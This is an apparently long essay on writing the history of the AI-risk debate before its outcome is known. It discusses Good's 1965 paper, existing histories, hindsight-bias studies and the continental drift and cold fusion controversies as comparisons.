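| There was a panic about AI in 2026 | Nothing, if "panic" only describes how people behaved | Only in that sense |

"Foresaw" is what linguists call a factive verb, like "realised", "knew" and "discovered". A writer who uses one commits herself to the truth of what follows it. One test is to make the sentence negative. "Good didn't realise that such machines would be uncontrollable" still implies that they would be. Replacing "realise" with "argue" removes that implication.

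"Precursor" is harder to classify. It can mean only that someone's work resembles a field of research that came later, and such a field now exists. But readers may take the word as praise for seeing a real danger early, so a historian who means only the resemblance should describe it.

"Panic" also has two meanings. It can describe frightened behaviour, so depositors who rush to withdraw their money are in a panic even if the bank turns out to be insolvent. A historian can look for evidence of such behaviour straight away. Critics who call concern about AI risk a panic usually mean that the fear has no basis, and a historian can't settle that until the outcome is known.

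Descriptions that depend on the ending are even harder to apply to people who give probabilities. Danto's examples are events that either happen or don't, but many people in the AI dispute give figures such as 10 per cent. Someone who says 10 per cent hasn't raised a false alarm if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If it does, it would be generous to say that she foresaw it, since she thought it nine times as likely not to happen. Neither description may ever fit her, but it will always be accurate to say that she put the chance at 10 per cent.

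### Good's 1965 paper in three versions

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. Designing machines is one of the things clever people do, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A historian who thinks AI is dangerous could put the paper like this:

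> In 1965 I. J. Good foresaw the problem that now occupies the leading AI companies. He realised that a machine cleverer than any person could build one cleverer still, and that people would be safe only if the machine helped them control it. Few of his colleagues took up the warning. By 1998 Good himself suspected that such machines would bring about human extinction.

A historian who thinks the danger imaginary could write this:

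> In 1965 I. J. Good predicted that someone would probably build a machine cleverer than any person by the end of the century, but nobody did. He also thought humanity's survival depended on building one soon, and humanity has survived without one. His "intelligence explosion" was speculation that later enthusiasts turned into something like a religion.

The third version keeps to dated statements and what people did with them:

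In 1965 I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but most of the paper discussed how to build the machine. In 1972 his friend Donald Michie chose the paper as reading for a conference on the social implications of machine intelligence. Vinge drew on it in a 1993 essay that raised the possibility of human extinction. In private notes from 1998, which the writer James Barrat later published, Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence.

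The first two versions get most of their effect from omission. The admirer omits the opening sentence, where Good wanted the machine built quickly, and the sceptic omits the condition about control. The historian Quentin Skinner held that we can't say someone meant something if he could never have accepted it as a description of what he meant. Good might well have accepted in 1965 that he had attached a condition to his optimism, but he would probably have been surprised to hear that he had written a warning. Van den Akker points out that Skinner's rule doesn't forbid narrative sentences, because they describe an event by its consequences rather than by what the person meant. "Early warning" combines both kinds of description, which makes it misleading here.

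Some of the sceptic's version doesn't depend on the ending. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so Good's forecast about timing failed. That doesn't show whether he was right about what would follow if somebody did build one.

In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) used archives to reconstruct the 1972 conference, where ten men met for several days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Her account makes it difficult to present Good as either a prophet whom everyone ignored or the leader of a movement. Michie put Good's paper on the reading list, but the two had been close friends since Bletchley Park, and two of the other papers he chose did not discuss social implications. The participants did discuss how systems too complicated to understand might lead to a loss of control. Michie asked them in a questionnaire, on the first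 day and again on the last, whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate take-over" by machines. At the end, they signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

The dated version also depends on later events. In 1965 a historian of computing would have had no special reason to pick out Good's paper. Histories include it because people later cared about its subject. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls it "seminal". The philosopher Louis Mink used "ideas seminal" as an example of something that exists only in stories told afterwards. But the word is safe to use now, because later writers did build on the paper, whether or not it was mistaken.

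### The endings that existing histories assume

Several authors have already written parts of this history, and they are fairly open about their positions. Burden et al. write as members of the field they describe, and finish by calling on readers to "redouble our efforts" against catastrophic risks. *An introduction to the history of AI* opens a 2023 issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, which also includes Powell's article. It presents the issue as a genealogy in the sense of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, an account that looks for many scattered beginnings instead of one origin. It aims to criticise how AI concentrates power. Powell objects that researchers preoccupied with future general AI neglect more immediate harms. *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), by Grba, an artist and scholar from Belgrade, offers what he calls a critical overview of speculation about AI.

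In 2023, the philosopher Émile Torres published *Human Extinction*, a history of the idea that humanity could die out. Torres once supported longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, but is now one of its fiercest critics. In the second half of the book, which is about ethics, Torres argues that going extinct would be very bad in most circumstances, but that the resulting absence of people might on balance be good.

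| History | Where the story starts | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden et al. | Turing in 1950 and Good in 1965, after a glance at *Frankenstein* | Mainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and later safety researchers |
| *An introduction to the history of AI* | The 1500s, when the verb "manage" entered English | States, armies, colonisers, companies and the workers whose labour they hide |
| Powell | Michie's plans for a conference, from 1970 | AI researchers and the people who paid for their meeting |
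| Grba | The bold claims of early AI research, and science fiction | Novelists, technology companies and philosophers of existential risk |
| Torres | Greek philosophers before Socrates | Thinkers who accepted or rejected the possibility of extinction |

The starting dates don't contradict one another, because each depends on what the author wants to explain. Van den Akker makes this point about two books on early globalisation, one about Andean travellers to the Spanish court in the sixteenth century and the other about Vermeer's world in the seventeenth. He says no trained historian would ask which had the right starting date. Similarly, an account of AI as a tool of management can reasonably start in the 1500s, and an account of AI safety research in 1965. But these accounts also describe people's fears as right or wrong, and the choice of what to explain can't settle which they were.

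Burden et al. describe thought about AI safety as "maturing" from speculation into a rigorous discipline, and say the speculations of the twentieth century "represent the nascent stirrings of the alignment problem". In this account, Good and Vinge matter because of what they contributed to the later field. The astronomer Martin Rees appears as a sceptic who compared belief in a coming singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable", because nobody then had the theory or observations to support such claims. They begin the next sentence with "Yet", which implies that Rees was right to doubt only until the field matured. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a later historian might report the same facts without the "Yet".

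The chapter's wording mainly assumes that the field has a real problem to work on, not that a catastrophe will happen. The chapter reviews objections to several steps of the argument and cites an estimate of a 5 per cent risk by 2070. The assumption of a real problem is modest if it means only that AI systems can pursue goals their makers didn't intend. But growing rigour is poor evidence for the stronger claims. Parapsychologists spent much of the twentieth century improving their controls and statistics without ever showing that telepathy exists.

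Grba assumes nearly the opposite. His survey traces "intellectual charlatanism" and "dubious academic research", and links ideas about superintelligence to "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". He describes people exploiting, leveraging and entertaining ideas more often than arguing for them. The two histories also describe the mathematician John von Neumann differently. Burden et al. present him as the first to speak of a singularity, in the 1950s, which places him near the start of a tradition. According to Grba, he considered the idea of runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it. Good then revived it, and Vinge and others developed it into an "eschatological vision", a prophecy about the end of the world. Von Neumann could have done both, since these are different ideas, but each history includes only the one that fits its account.

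Some of Grba's criticisms would still hold after an AI catastrophe. He complains that Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* deals superficially with ethics and explains little about why human goals conflict, which readers can check against the book. "Charlatanism" is an accusation of dishonesty, so it depends on what people believed when they spoke. But "fantasy" fairly describes a fear only if the thing feared can't or won't happen, and Grba doesn't know whether it will.

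*An introduction to the history of AI* depends much less on the outcome, because the later event it uses to describe the past is the AI industry of 2023, which already existed. Its four themes are hidden labour, encoded behaviour, disingenuous rhetoric and cognitive injustice (the narrowing of what counts as knowledge), and none of them depends on whether superintelligence is possible. It does say that ChatGPT's output is "better understood" as pastiche, a judgment about AI's ability that later systems may make look dated. A permanent loss of control would probably change the story more than its authors expect. The five centuries in which administrators gradually handed decisions to impersonal systems would then look like early steps toward that loss, and a historian could start at the same date but write a different history.

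Torres divides the past into "existential moods", long periods in which people shared roughly the same attitude to extinction. For most of Western history, Torres argues, hardly anyone thought that humanity could disappear for good. The mood changed in the 1850s, when physicists worked out that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, and again after the atomic bombs of 1945. These are claims about what people believed, so evidence from the time can support or refute them. The most recent mood, in which many people expect this century to be more dangerous than the last, is the only one whose fears are still largely untested. Even if the earlier changes in mood followed real discoveries, this doesn't show that the latest fear is also a discovery.

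Powell shows how much a historian can establish that does not depend on how AI turns out. She found that Michie first called his conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker" and later replaced "responsibility" with "implications". She also corrected the philosopher Margaret Boden, who had written that the AI pioneer John McCarthy refused to attend. McCarthy attended as an expert speaker, although he thought it too early to speculate.

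She does use narrative sentences. She writes that many of the group's predictions "came to pass", and names cut-throat competition and programs that nobody can understand. Those things have happened, so the phrase is justified. She doesn't treat the success as proof of expertise, because the harms came from neural networks, a method the group hadn't considered. She doesn't include the "ultimate take-over" in her list. Her wording goes beyond her evidence only when she writes that the researchers delayed action to mitigate the risks. That is fair for competition and surveillance. For a machine takeover, "delayed" suggests that there was something to act on, and if there never was, the researchers were right not to act.

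### Expecting an ending

Not knowing how the story ends should at least protect these authors from hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Fischhoff gave five groups of students the same short account of the Gurkha war. He told four of the groups that the war had ended in one of four possible ways, a different one for each group, and told the fifth nothing about the ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

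| Outcome | Average chance given by readers told nothing | Average chance given by readers told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gurkha victory | 21 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |

The readers also gave more weight to the facts that fitted the outcome they had heard. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked people who had been told an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome as too likely, so trying to ignore an ending isn't enough to remove its influence.

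The four outcomes exclude one another, so at least three of the groups had been told something false, yet their estimates shifted as well. Believing that they knew the ending was enough. Writing before the outcome may therefore not protect a historian who is sure that AI will kill everyone, or sure that it won't. That historian may be in much the same state as a student who has just read that the Gurkhas won.

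Fischhoff didn't test people who merely expected an outcome, and expecting one probably has a weaker effect than being told it. But other experiments suggest that an expectation can be strong enough to affect how people judge evidence. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one with evidence that it does and one with evidence that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both said they became more certain of their views. A historian with a firm view of AI could judge the sources in a whole archive the same way.

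Writing before the outcome is known therefore still has an advantage, though a smaller one than it seems. Once the outcome is known, nearly every historian knows the same ending and may lean the same way, which makes the bias hard to notice. Burden et al. and Grba, writing before then, lean in opposite directions, so a reader who compares their accounts of von Neumann can see roughly what each has left out.

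Historians can also collect better testimony now than they could once the outcome is known. Before President Nixon went to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their answers. When students believed something had happened, most remembered giving it a higher chance than they had. Good died in 2009, but Yudkowsky, Bostrom and most of their critics are alive. A historian who interviews them in 2026 can record what they expect and how sure they are, while one who waits for the outcome will have to rely on their memories.

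## Continental drift before and after plate tectonics

Geologists wrote histories of the dispute over continental drift while it was still open, and historians wrote new ones after it closed in the late 1960s. Both groups described the same early events, so some of the differences between their accounts come from the historians knowing how the dispute ended.

### Wegener's proposal

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, thought that today's continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since moved thousands of kilometres apart. He first lectured on the idea in Frankfurt in January 1912, and published two papers that year and a book in 1915, titled *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* in English.

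On a map, Africa and South America look as if they fit together, and Wegener found that much else matched when he joined them. A belt of folded mountains at the Cape seemed to continue in the hills south of Buenos Aires. Some of the same fossil plants and reptiles occurred on both sides of the ocean. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets had scraped the rocks of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, and some of those rocks now lie in the tropics. A single ice cap could have done all the scraping if the continents had lain together around the South Pole, whereas if they had always been where they are now, ice must have covered low ground near the equator. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper on which the lines of print run on from one piece to the next.

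Geologists already had other explanations. Many thought that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk, and that mountains were wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth. By 1912 both ideas faced serious objections. The theory of a cooling Earth had left out the heat from radioactive rocks. Continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock, so a bridge of continental rock shouldn't sink. Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016) adds that bridges that rose and sank should have made the sea flood the land, but geologists had found no record of such floods.

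### The New York symposium

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed continental drift in New York on 15 November 1926. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, a Dutch geologist who worked for an American oil company and favoured drift, organised the meeting. He collected its papers, along with others by people who had not attended, in *Theory of continental drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis, Chamberlin and others, 1928).

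The longest attack came from Charles Schuchert of Yale, an expert on fossils and ancient geography. In *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement* (Schuchert, 1928), he reported gaps of up to 1,500 miles when he tried to fit the Americas against Europe and Africa. The abstracts of the whole volume are in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011). "Fixists" thought the continents had stayed in place, and "mobilists" thought they had moved. The main critics raised these objections:

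| Critic | Main objections in the abstract | About forces or the strength of rock? |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey Willis | Similar outlines prove nothing, and real movement would have broken up the matching coasts | No |
| Charles Schuchert | The coasts fit badly, and the two sides share 5 per cent of fossil species where drift requires 50 to 75 | No |
| David White | If continents could split, they should have done so in earlier upheavals | No |
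| Rollin Chamberlin | The theory describes a single break-up that doesn't fit the geological record, and geophysics doesn't support the causes | Partly |
| Chester Longwell | The known horizontal forces are tiny, and the match of the coasts is probably an accident | Partly |
| William Bowie | A weak sea floor could not hold up its own mountains or produce violent earthquakes | Mostly |
| Edward Berry | The presentation is unscientific, and the theory raises more problems about fossils than it solves | Partly |

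Longwell, also at Yale, made his point about coasts by fitting Australia neatly into the Arabian Sea, where nobody thought it had ever been.

Other contributors were more receptive to drift. John Joly of Dublin thought continental movement "not improbable" at times when the rock beneath was fluid. Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins didn't find Wegener's reasoning wholly convincing but gave the theory "a great degree of probability". Even Schuchert allowed that continents appeared to have moved horizontally to some extent. Van der Gracht concluded that most critics objected to Wegener's version rather than to any large movement. He was not neutral, but several of the abstracts support his conclusion.

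Many later writers treat the 1926 meeting as the day American geology turned against drift. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift extensively before then. He also argues that the meeting's papers were not good enough to justify rejecting every form of the idea.

### From convection currents to the sea floor

Arthur Holmes, a British expert on radioactivity and the age of rocks, proposed a different way to move continents. He calculated that if the rock in the Earth's deep interior had only one seven-hundredth of the radioactivity of basalt, it would still produce about 24 times as much heat each year as all volcanoes released. Something had to carry this heat away, and Holmes thought hot rock rose in slow currents, spread out beneath the crust and sank again after cooling. Such currents could pull a continent apart and carry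 the pieces at around 5 centimetres a year, with new ocean floor forming behind them and old floor sinking in front.

In 1927 Holmes offered Schuchert a paper on this for the *American Journal of Science*, and Schuchert turned it down. The full version appeared in Glasgow in 1931, where few Americans saw it.

The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had meanwhile compared the rocks of South America and Africa in the field. His book *Our Wandering Continents* (1937) made the fullest case for drift since Wegener's death in 1930. Master reports in *The reception of "Our Wandering Continents" (1937)* that the geological establishment rejected the book quite severely, especially in North America.

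In the 1950s researchers found a way to measure where a continent had been. When lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and can keep that direction for hundreds of millions of years. The field is level at the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. In between, the tangent of its dip is twice the tangent of the latitude, so lava with a dip of 49 degrees cooled at a latitude of about 30 degrees, wherever it is now. (A single lava flow can mislead, so researchers average many.)

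Keith Runcorn, Edward Irving and others in Britain used such rocks to plot where the magnetic pole had been at different times. At first they could explain the results by supposing that the whole outer Earth had shifted relative to the pole. By 1956 they had one track for Europe and another for North America, and the two were well apart for much of the past. Since the Earth had only one north magnetic pole at a time, the simplest explanation was that the continents had moved relative to each other. Closing the Atlantic on a map brought the tracks much closer together. Many geologists remained unconvinced, partly because they doubted that old rocks kept a reliable magnetic record.

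In 1962 Harry Hess of Princeton suggested that the sea floor was spreading. Hot rock rose at underwater ridges, formed new floor and moved off to both sides, while old floor sank back into the Earth at deep trenches. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so spreading floor should carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, in the same order on both sides of a ridge. The stripes would also show how fast the floor was moving. If the floor 10 kilometres from a ridge formed 700,000 years ago, that side has moved about 1.4 centimetres a year. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper.

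By 1966 a research ship had recorded magnetic stripes on either side of a South Pacific ridge that nearly mirrored each other. According to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, general acceptance came quickly once the sea-floor evidence appeared. By 1968 researchers had worked out plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of large stiff plates that carry continents and ocean floor. The dispute had reached closure by sound argument, although a few geologists never changed their minds.

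### Histories written while the question was open

Wegener himself wrote one of the first histories of continental drift. In the 1922 German edition of his book, it starts on page 3 and ends by page 8. He listed earlier writers and judged them by how close they had come to his view. He wrote, for example, that H. Wettstein's 1880 book leaned towards moving continents "among many absurdities". This was Whig history, written before his theory had won. Wegener admitted that nobody had properly examined the subject's history and said he did not intend to.

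Du Toit extended the list of forerunners back to 1620 and Francis Bacon. Wegmann, who was planning field research in Greenland, used that list in *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions* (1948), which spends about five pages on a more detached account of how the dispute had developed. He announced four stages but labelled only three. In the first, people proposed drift several times and nobody took it seriously. Wegener's papers began the second, and in the third other geologists modified his theory. Wegmann gave Wegener more space than anyone else and included a story that Wegener wrote down his ideas aboard ship in 1912 because he feared he might die crossing Greenland.

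Wegmann thought that Wegener's merit was to have started a serious debate. But he compared Wegener unfavourably with Darwin, who had spent about twenty years collecting arguments, whereas Wegener published a supposition and then kept changing it. Wegmann was just as hard on some of Wegener's followers, complaining that certain biologists had Greenland "move about like a ferry-boat" to pick up animals and plants from other continents. He never said whether the continents had moved. His account of how people used the hypothesis, as a target, an established fact or a source of tests, needed little rewriting after 1966, and neither did the fieldwork he set out to test it.

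American students mostly learned about the dispute from *Physical Geology*, a textbook that Longwell helped revise for forty years. He discussed drift in only one place in each edition. In 1939 he explained how convection currents might move continents but called the idea "highly speculative". He mentioned Wegener only in the reading list, which described Wegener's book as "an entertaining volume". In 1955 he called drift a "daring hypothesis" that raised as many questions as it answered. In 1962 he added that its difficulties did not yet condemn it and that drift and convection were both "hypotheses on trial".

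Krill takes the last phrase to mean that Longwell regarded drift as a suspect and hoped for a conviction. That reading relies heavily on hindsight. "On trial" can also mean "being tested", and Longwell had just written that the difficulties did not condemn either idea. The phrase was a fair description of the dispute in 1962, and certainly a fairer one than "entertaining".

Wegener's reputation rested on more than continental drift. An early *Obituary* ranked him as high in polar exploration as in geophysics and called him the "originator of the theory of continental drift", apparently without judging whether the theory was true. Meteorologists of the early 1950s remembered him for explaining how ice crystals grow in clouds.

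Professional historians largely ignored the dispute while it was open. Frank Dawson Adams's *The Birth and Development of the Geological Sciences* (1938) stops in the early nineteenth century, and Charles Gillispie's *Genesis and Geology* (1951) stops at about 1850. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) doesn't use drift as an example. After plate tectonics, some geologists claimed that Kuhn's model fitted their revolution exactly. According to Brush, in *Whole Earth History*, that claim provoked historians and philosophers into a vigorous debate about the episode. Historians and philosophers therefore took up the subject once they knew the answer, and most earlier accounts came from geologists with an interest in it.

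### Histories written after acceptance

Longwell revised his own history in 1969, when he was 82. He wrote that the early supporters of drift may have been right but had based most of their case on the wrong reasons. The chapter had several possible authors, and Krill attributes the passage to Longwell because of its style. Longwell did not mention that he had argued against drift for four decades.

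The geologists Ursula Marvin and Anthony Hallam each published a history of continental drift in 1973. Unlike earlier writers, they had to explain why so many experts had been wrong. In a later book, quoted by Pellegrini (2019), Hallam answered that discoveries "made before their time" will almost certainly meet neglect or strong opposition. This mostly restates what happened rather than explaining it, since people say a discovery came before its time only when others accept it later.

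Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, argues that the time was in fact ripe for a new theory. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Longwell himself wrote in 1926 that drift promised to solve some troublesome puzzles. Geologists knew they needed a new theory, but most American geologists did not want it to be drift.

Homer Le Grand's *Drifting Continents and Shifting Theories* (1988) and Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy* (2012) look closely at where geologists worked and what they specialised in. Frankel divides the dispute into smaller controversies, each with its own evidence. This helps to explain why geologists in the southern hemisphere, who worked among the ice-scraped rocks, tended to favour drift more than those around the North Atlantic, where the fit was less obvious. It also helps to explain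 how someone could reject drift for good reasons and still be wrong.

Krill's book is a partisan history, and he is open about it. He began by feeling that the rejection of continental drift was a scandal, looked for a cover-up and reports that he found one. His best evidence is a set of maps in a 1949 Yale textbook. Its author, Carl Dunbar, had an artist paint clouds on them. Krill thinks the clouds hid land off the American coast that would have suggested Africa had once been there. Dunbar said he added them because critics had rightly objected to maps that did not distinguish evidence from guesswork. He could have had both motives, but Krill can't show what he was thinking. Dunbar also hid parts of other regions, which Krill explains as a way to draw attention away from the Atlantic.

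Later accounts also seem to exaggerate the hostility of the 1920s. The Geological Society's *100 years of mobilism* says most geologists "rejected furiously" Wegener's ideas. Yet a report in *Nature* in 1923 called a British discussion of them "lively but inconclusive", and another described South African geologists as suspending judgment. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes Wegener sitting and smoking in New York while speakers insult him. Krill dismisses the smoking as an embellishment, and it is doubtful that Wegener was there.

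Some of the early judgments survived the change of ending:

| Judgment | Who made it, and when | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| The matching coasts are probably an accident | Longwell, 1928 | Wrong |
| Land bridges once crossed the Atlantic and sank | Schuchert and Willis, 1932 | Wrong |
| The forces Wegener proposed are too weak | Harold Jeffreys and other geophysicists, 1920s | Right |
| The North Atlantic is much older than Wegener said | British geologists, reported in 1923 | Right |
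| Wegener wrote like an advocate | Willis, 1928 | Disputed |
| Wegener started the serious debate | Wegmann, 1948 | Still accepted |

### Whether drift failed for want of a mechanism

According to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, the usual textbook explanation is that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a credible cause. The best-known case against this explanation is Oreskes's *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), whose first part is titled "Not the Mechanism".

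Several mechanisms were available in the 1920s. Besides Holmes's currents, Joly suggested that radioactive heat periodically melted the rock beneath the continents, and Daly suggested that continents slid downhill. None was proven, but geologists had accepted other things before they could explain them. Van der Gracht gave the New York meeting an example from his student days, when leading geologists denied that huge sheets of rock could have slid over one another in the Alps. Fieldwork later left no doubt that they had, though how the sheets had moved was still "almost as much a riddle" in 1926 as before. In the 1960s, too, most geologists accepted that plates moved while still arguing about what moved them.

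Oreskes looks instead at how Americans did geology. Bowie worked for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, which corrected its measurements with a model named after John Pratt. In Pratt's model, every block of crust reaches down to the same depth and high ground consists of lighter rock. Drift implied that mountains were thick piles of crushed crust with deep roots, as in a rival model, so accepting it would have cast doubt on a method that gave good results.

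Schuchert instead objected that drift was incompatible with the principle of interpreting the distant past by comparing it with the present. American geologists were also taught to weigh several hypotheses at once and to be wary of anyone who started with one and gathered support for it. Willis complained that Wegener's book read as if it had been written by "an advocate rather than by an impartial investigator".

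This explains why many Europeans and South Africans took drift more seriously than Americans did. The textbook answer, that drift lacked a mechanism, can't explain the difference, because Europeans and South Africans had no better mechanism than Americans did.

But Oreskes's argument is less effective against the stronger objection that continental movement was physically impossible, not just unexplained. Wegener had continents pushing through the ocean floor, and earthquake waves showed that the floor was stiff. In 1958 Longwell set aside "the problem of a propelling force" and still thought it highly improbable that continents could creep through such rock. Holmes's theory largely avoided this difficulty because the floor moved as well. Longwell had explained that theory to students in 1939, so it is hard to see why he ignored it in 1958.

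Supporters of drift also took its lack of a mechanism seriously. Van der Gracht called it the most serious objection, and Hess later considered it a major problem for the theory. The missing mechanism was probably a real reason for doubt, though not enough to explain why Americans rejected drift so firmly.

Krill goes further than Oreskes, saying that Schuchert and Longwell avoided the argument about mechanism in 1928 because Holmes's letters had already shown them the answer. But Longwell did use the argument. The abstract of his paper, which Krill reprints, says that geophysicists recognise "only tiny forces acting horizontally on the continents".

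### How much of Wegener's theory was true

"Wegener was right" is true of his main claim and false of several others. His belief comes apart in much the same way as the belief in catastrophic AI risk:

| What Wegener claimed | Present view |
|---|---|
| The continents on either side of the Atlantic were once joined | Right |
| They have moved thousands of kilometres apart | Right |
| South America and Africa separated in the Cretaceous period | Right |
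| Pangaea had existed throughout the Palaeozoic era | Wrong; most of its northern pieces joined only near the end of that era |
| Greenland and Norway separated during the recent ice ages | Wrong; they began to separate about 55 million years ago |
| Continents push through the ocean floor | Wrong; plates carry both |
| Forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides move them | Wrong; they are far too weak |
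| Greenland moves about 36 metres a year | Wrong; it moves about 2 centimetres a year relative to Europe |

Wegener based his choice of forces on the positions of mountains. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s*, a chapter of Oreskes's book, explains that he saw many great ranges on the western edges of continents or on the side nearest the equator. If mountains form at the front of a moving continent, continents must be moving west and towards the equator. The Earth's rotation produces a slight push towards the equator, and the tides produce a slight drag to the west. Both forces are real, but Jeffreys and others showed that they were much too small to move continents. Wegener kept them as his preferred causes, although in 1929 he wrote that convection currents might play a part and that research on the forces was "still in its infancy".

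The figure for Greenland came from measurements of longitude, which depend on exactly when stars cross the sky. Two measurements in western Greenland in 1922 and 1927 differed by about 0.9 seconds. At that latitude one second is roughly 200 metres, so Greenland seemed to have moved about 180 metres in five years, or 36 metres a year. In the last edition of his book, Wegener treated this as direct proof of drift.

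The true movement over those five years was about 10 centimetres. To detect it, the observers would have needed to time the stars to about half a thousandth of a second. Their measurement was almost entirely error, and the resulting speed was about 1,800 times too high. So the observation that Wegener considered most direct was worthless, while the fossils and scraped rocks that his critics called circumstantial had correctly indicated that the continents had moved. A historian who accepted drift in 1930 because of the Greenland figure would have reached the right conclusion from bad evidence.

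Plate tectonics also changed what the theory was about. Wegener wanted to explain the movement of continents, which Ocean Science History calls an "epiphenomenon", or side effect, in the modern theory. He did suggest in 1912 that the floor of the Atlantic was splitting open along its central ridge and filling with fresh hot rock, which is close to Hess's idea fifty years later, but he dropped this from his later work.

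### The rejected theories that stayed rejected

Skeptic tells the familiar story that Wegener, who had little formal training in geology, was ahead of his time and scorned by "those who were in scientific power." He was less of an outsider than this suggests, since he became a professor of meteorology and geophysics at Graz in 1924. The Mountain Mystery's *After Wegener* (2014) says that his name was once used as a warning against breaking with tradition and now inspires people to stand by their convictions. Both lessons come from a single case, which can't show how often rejected ideas turn out to be true.

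Nobody keeps a full list of rejected theories, so it is hard to estimate what proportion later prove right. Popular histories are a poor guide. Suppose geologists rejected 100 proposals and 2 of them later proved right. If popular histories cover both successes but only 3 of the 98 failures, 40 per cent of the rejected ideas their readers meet will have been correct, compared with a true rate of 2 per cent.

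Hanns Hörbiger, an Austrian engineer, published a theory of the heavens in 1913, a year after Wegener's first lecture. He held that ice was the basic material of the universe and that earlier moons had crashed into the Earth. He won a large popular following, but astronomers rightly dismissed him, and few people now remember him. Someone who holds an unpopular view about AI today, whether alarming or reassuring, can point out that experts rejected Wegener too, but experts also rejected Hörbiger, so their rejection does not show that a view is right.

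Even the people who were right about drift were not reliable as a group. The American astronomer William Pickering proposed in 1907 that the continents had split apart when the Moon tore itself out of the Earth. Amadeus Grabau, an American palaeontologist working in China, drew good maps of Pangaea but thought the pull of some unknown object in space kept it near the South Pole. The Australian geologist S. Warren Carey organised a symposium on drift in Tasmania in 1956, when most Americans still rejected it, and showed that South America and Africa fitted together very closely below sea level. He then argued that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding. Hardly any geologists agree with him, but he held that view until his death in 2002.

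## Cold fusion, a verdict reached early and still contested

Geologists argued about continental drift for half a century before they agreed that continents move. Most physicists took only weeks to reject cold fusion, the 1989 claim that atomic nuclei can fuse in a jar of water at about room temperature, and most still reject it. But a small community of researchers has kept working on it, and historians have ended their accounts of these events in several different ways.

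### The claim of March 1989

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann, a leading British electrochemist, and Stanley Pons, a chemist at the University of Utah, held a press conference in Salt Lake City. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. Their negative electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They said some of their cells gave off far more heat than the current or any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Fusion powers the Sun, and such a cell might have provided almost unlimited clean energy. They were in a hurry because Steven Jones, at nearby Brigham Young University, was about to report something similar, though he claimed only a faint trace of neutrons and no useful heat.

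Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when brought extremely close together. Steven Koonin of Caltech and Michael Nauenberg calculated in 1989 that the two nuclei in a molecule of deuterium gas would fuse about once in 10⁵⁶ years. At that rate, a piece of palladium containing 10²² such pairs would produce one fusion every 10³⁴ years, but it would need more than a trillion every second to give off one watt. Palladium also holds its deuterium nuclei further apart than the gas does.

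The missing radiation was just as hard to explain. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a fast neutron about half the time. Fusion that generates one watt of heat should therefore release roughly 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood beside the cell for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons remained healthy and reported only about 40,000 neutrons a second. They suggested that most of the heat came from a previously unknown nuclear process.

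### The attempts to repeat it

Laboratories around the world tried the experiment at once. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes how the attempt there began as a lark by a couple of postdocs and took over a nuclear astrophysics facility for months. Georgia Tech announced that it had found neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector had been responding to heat.

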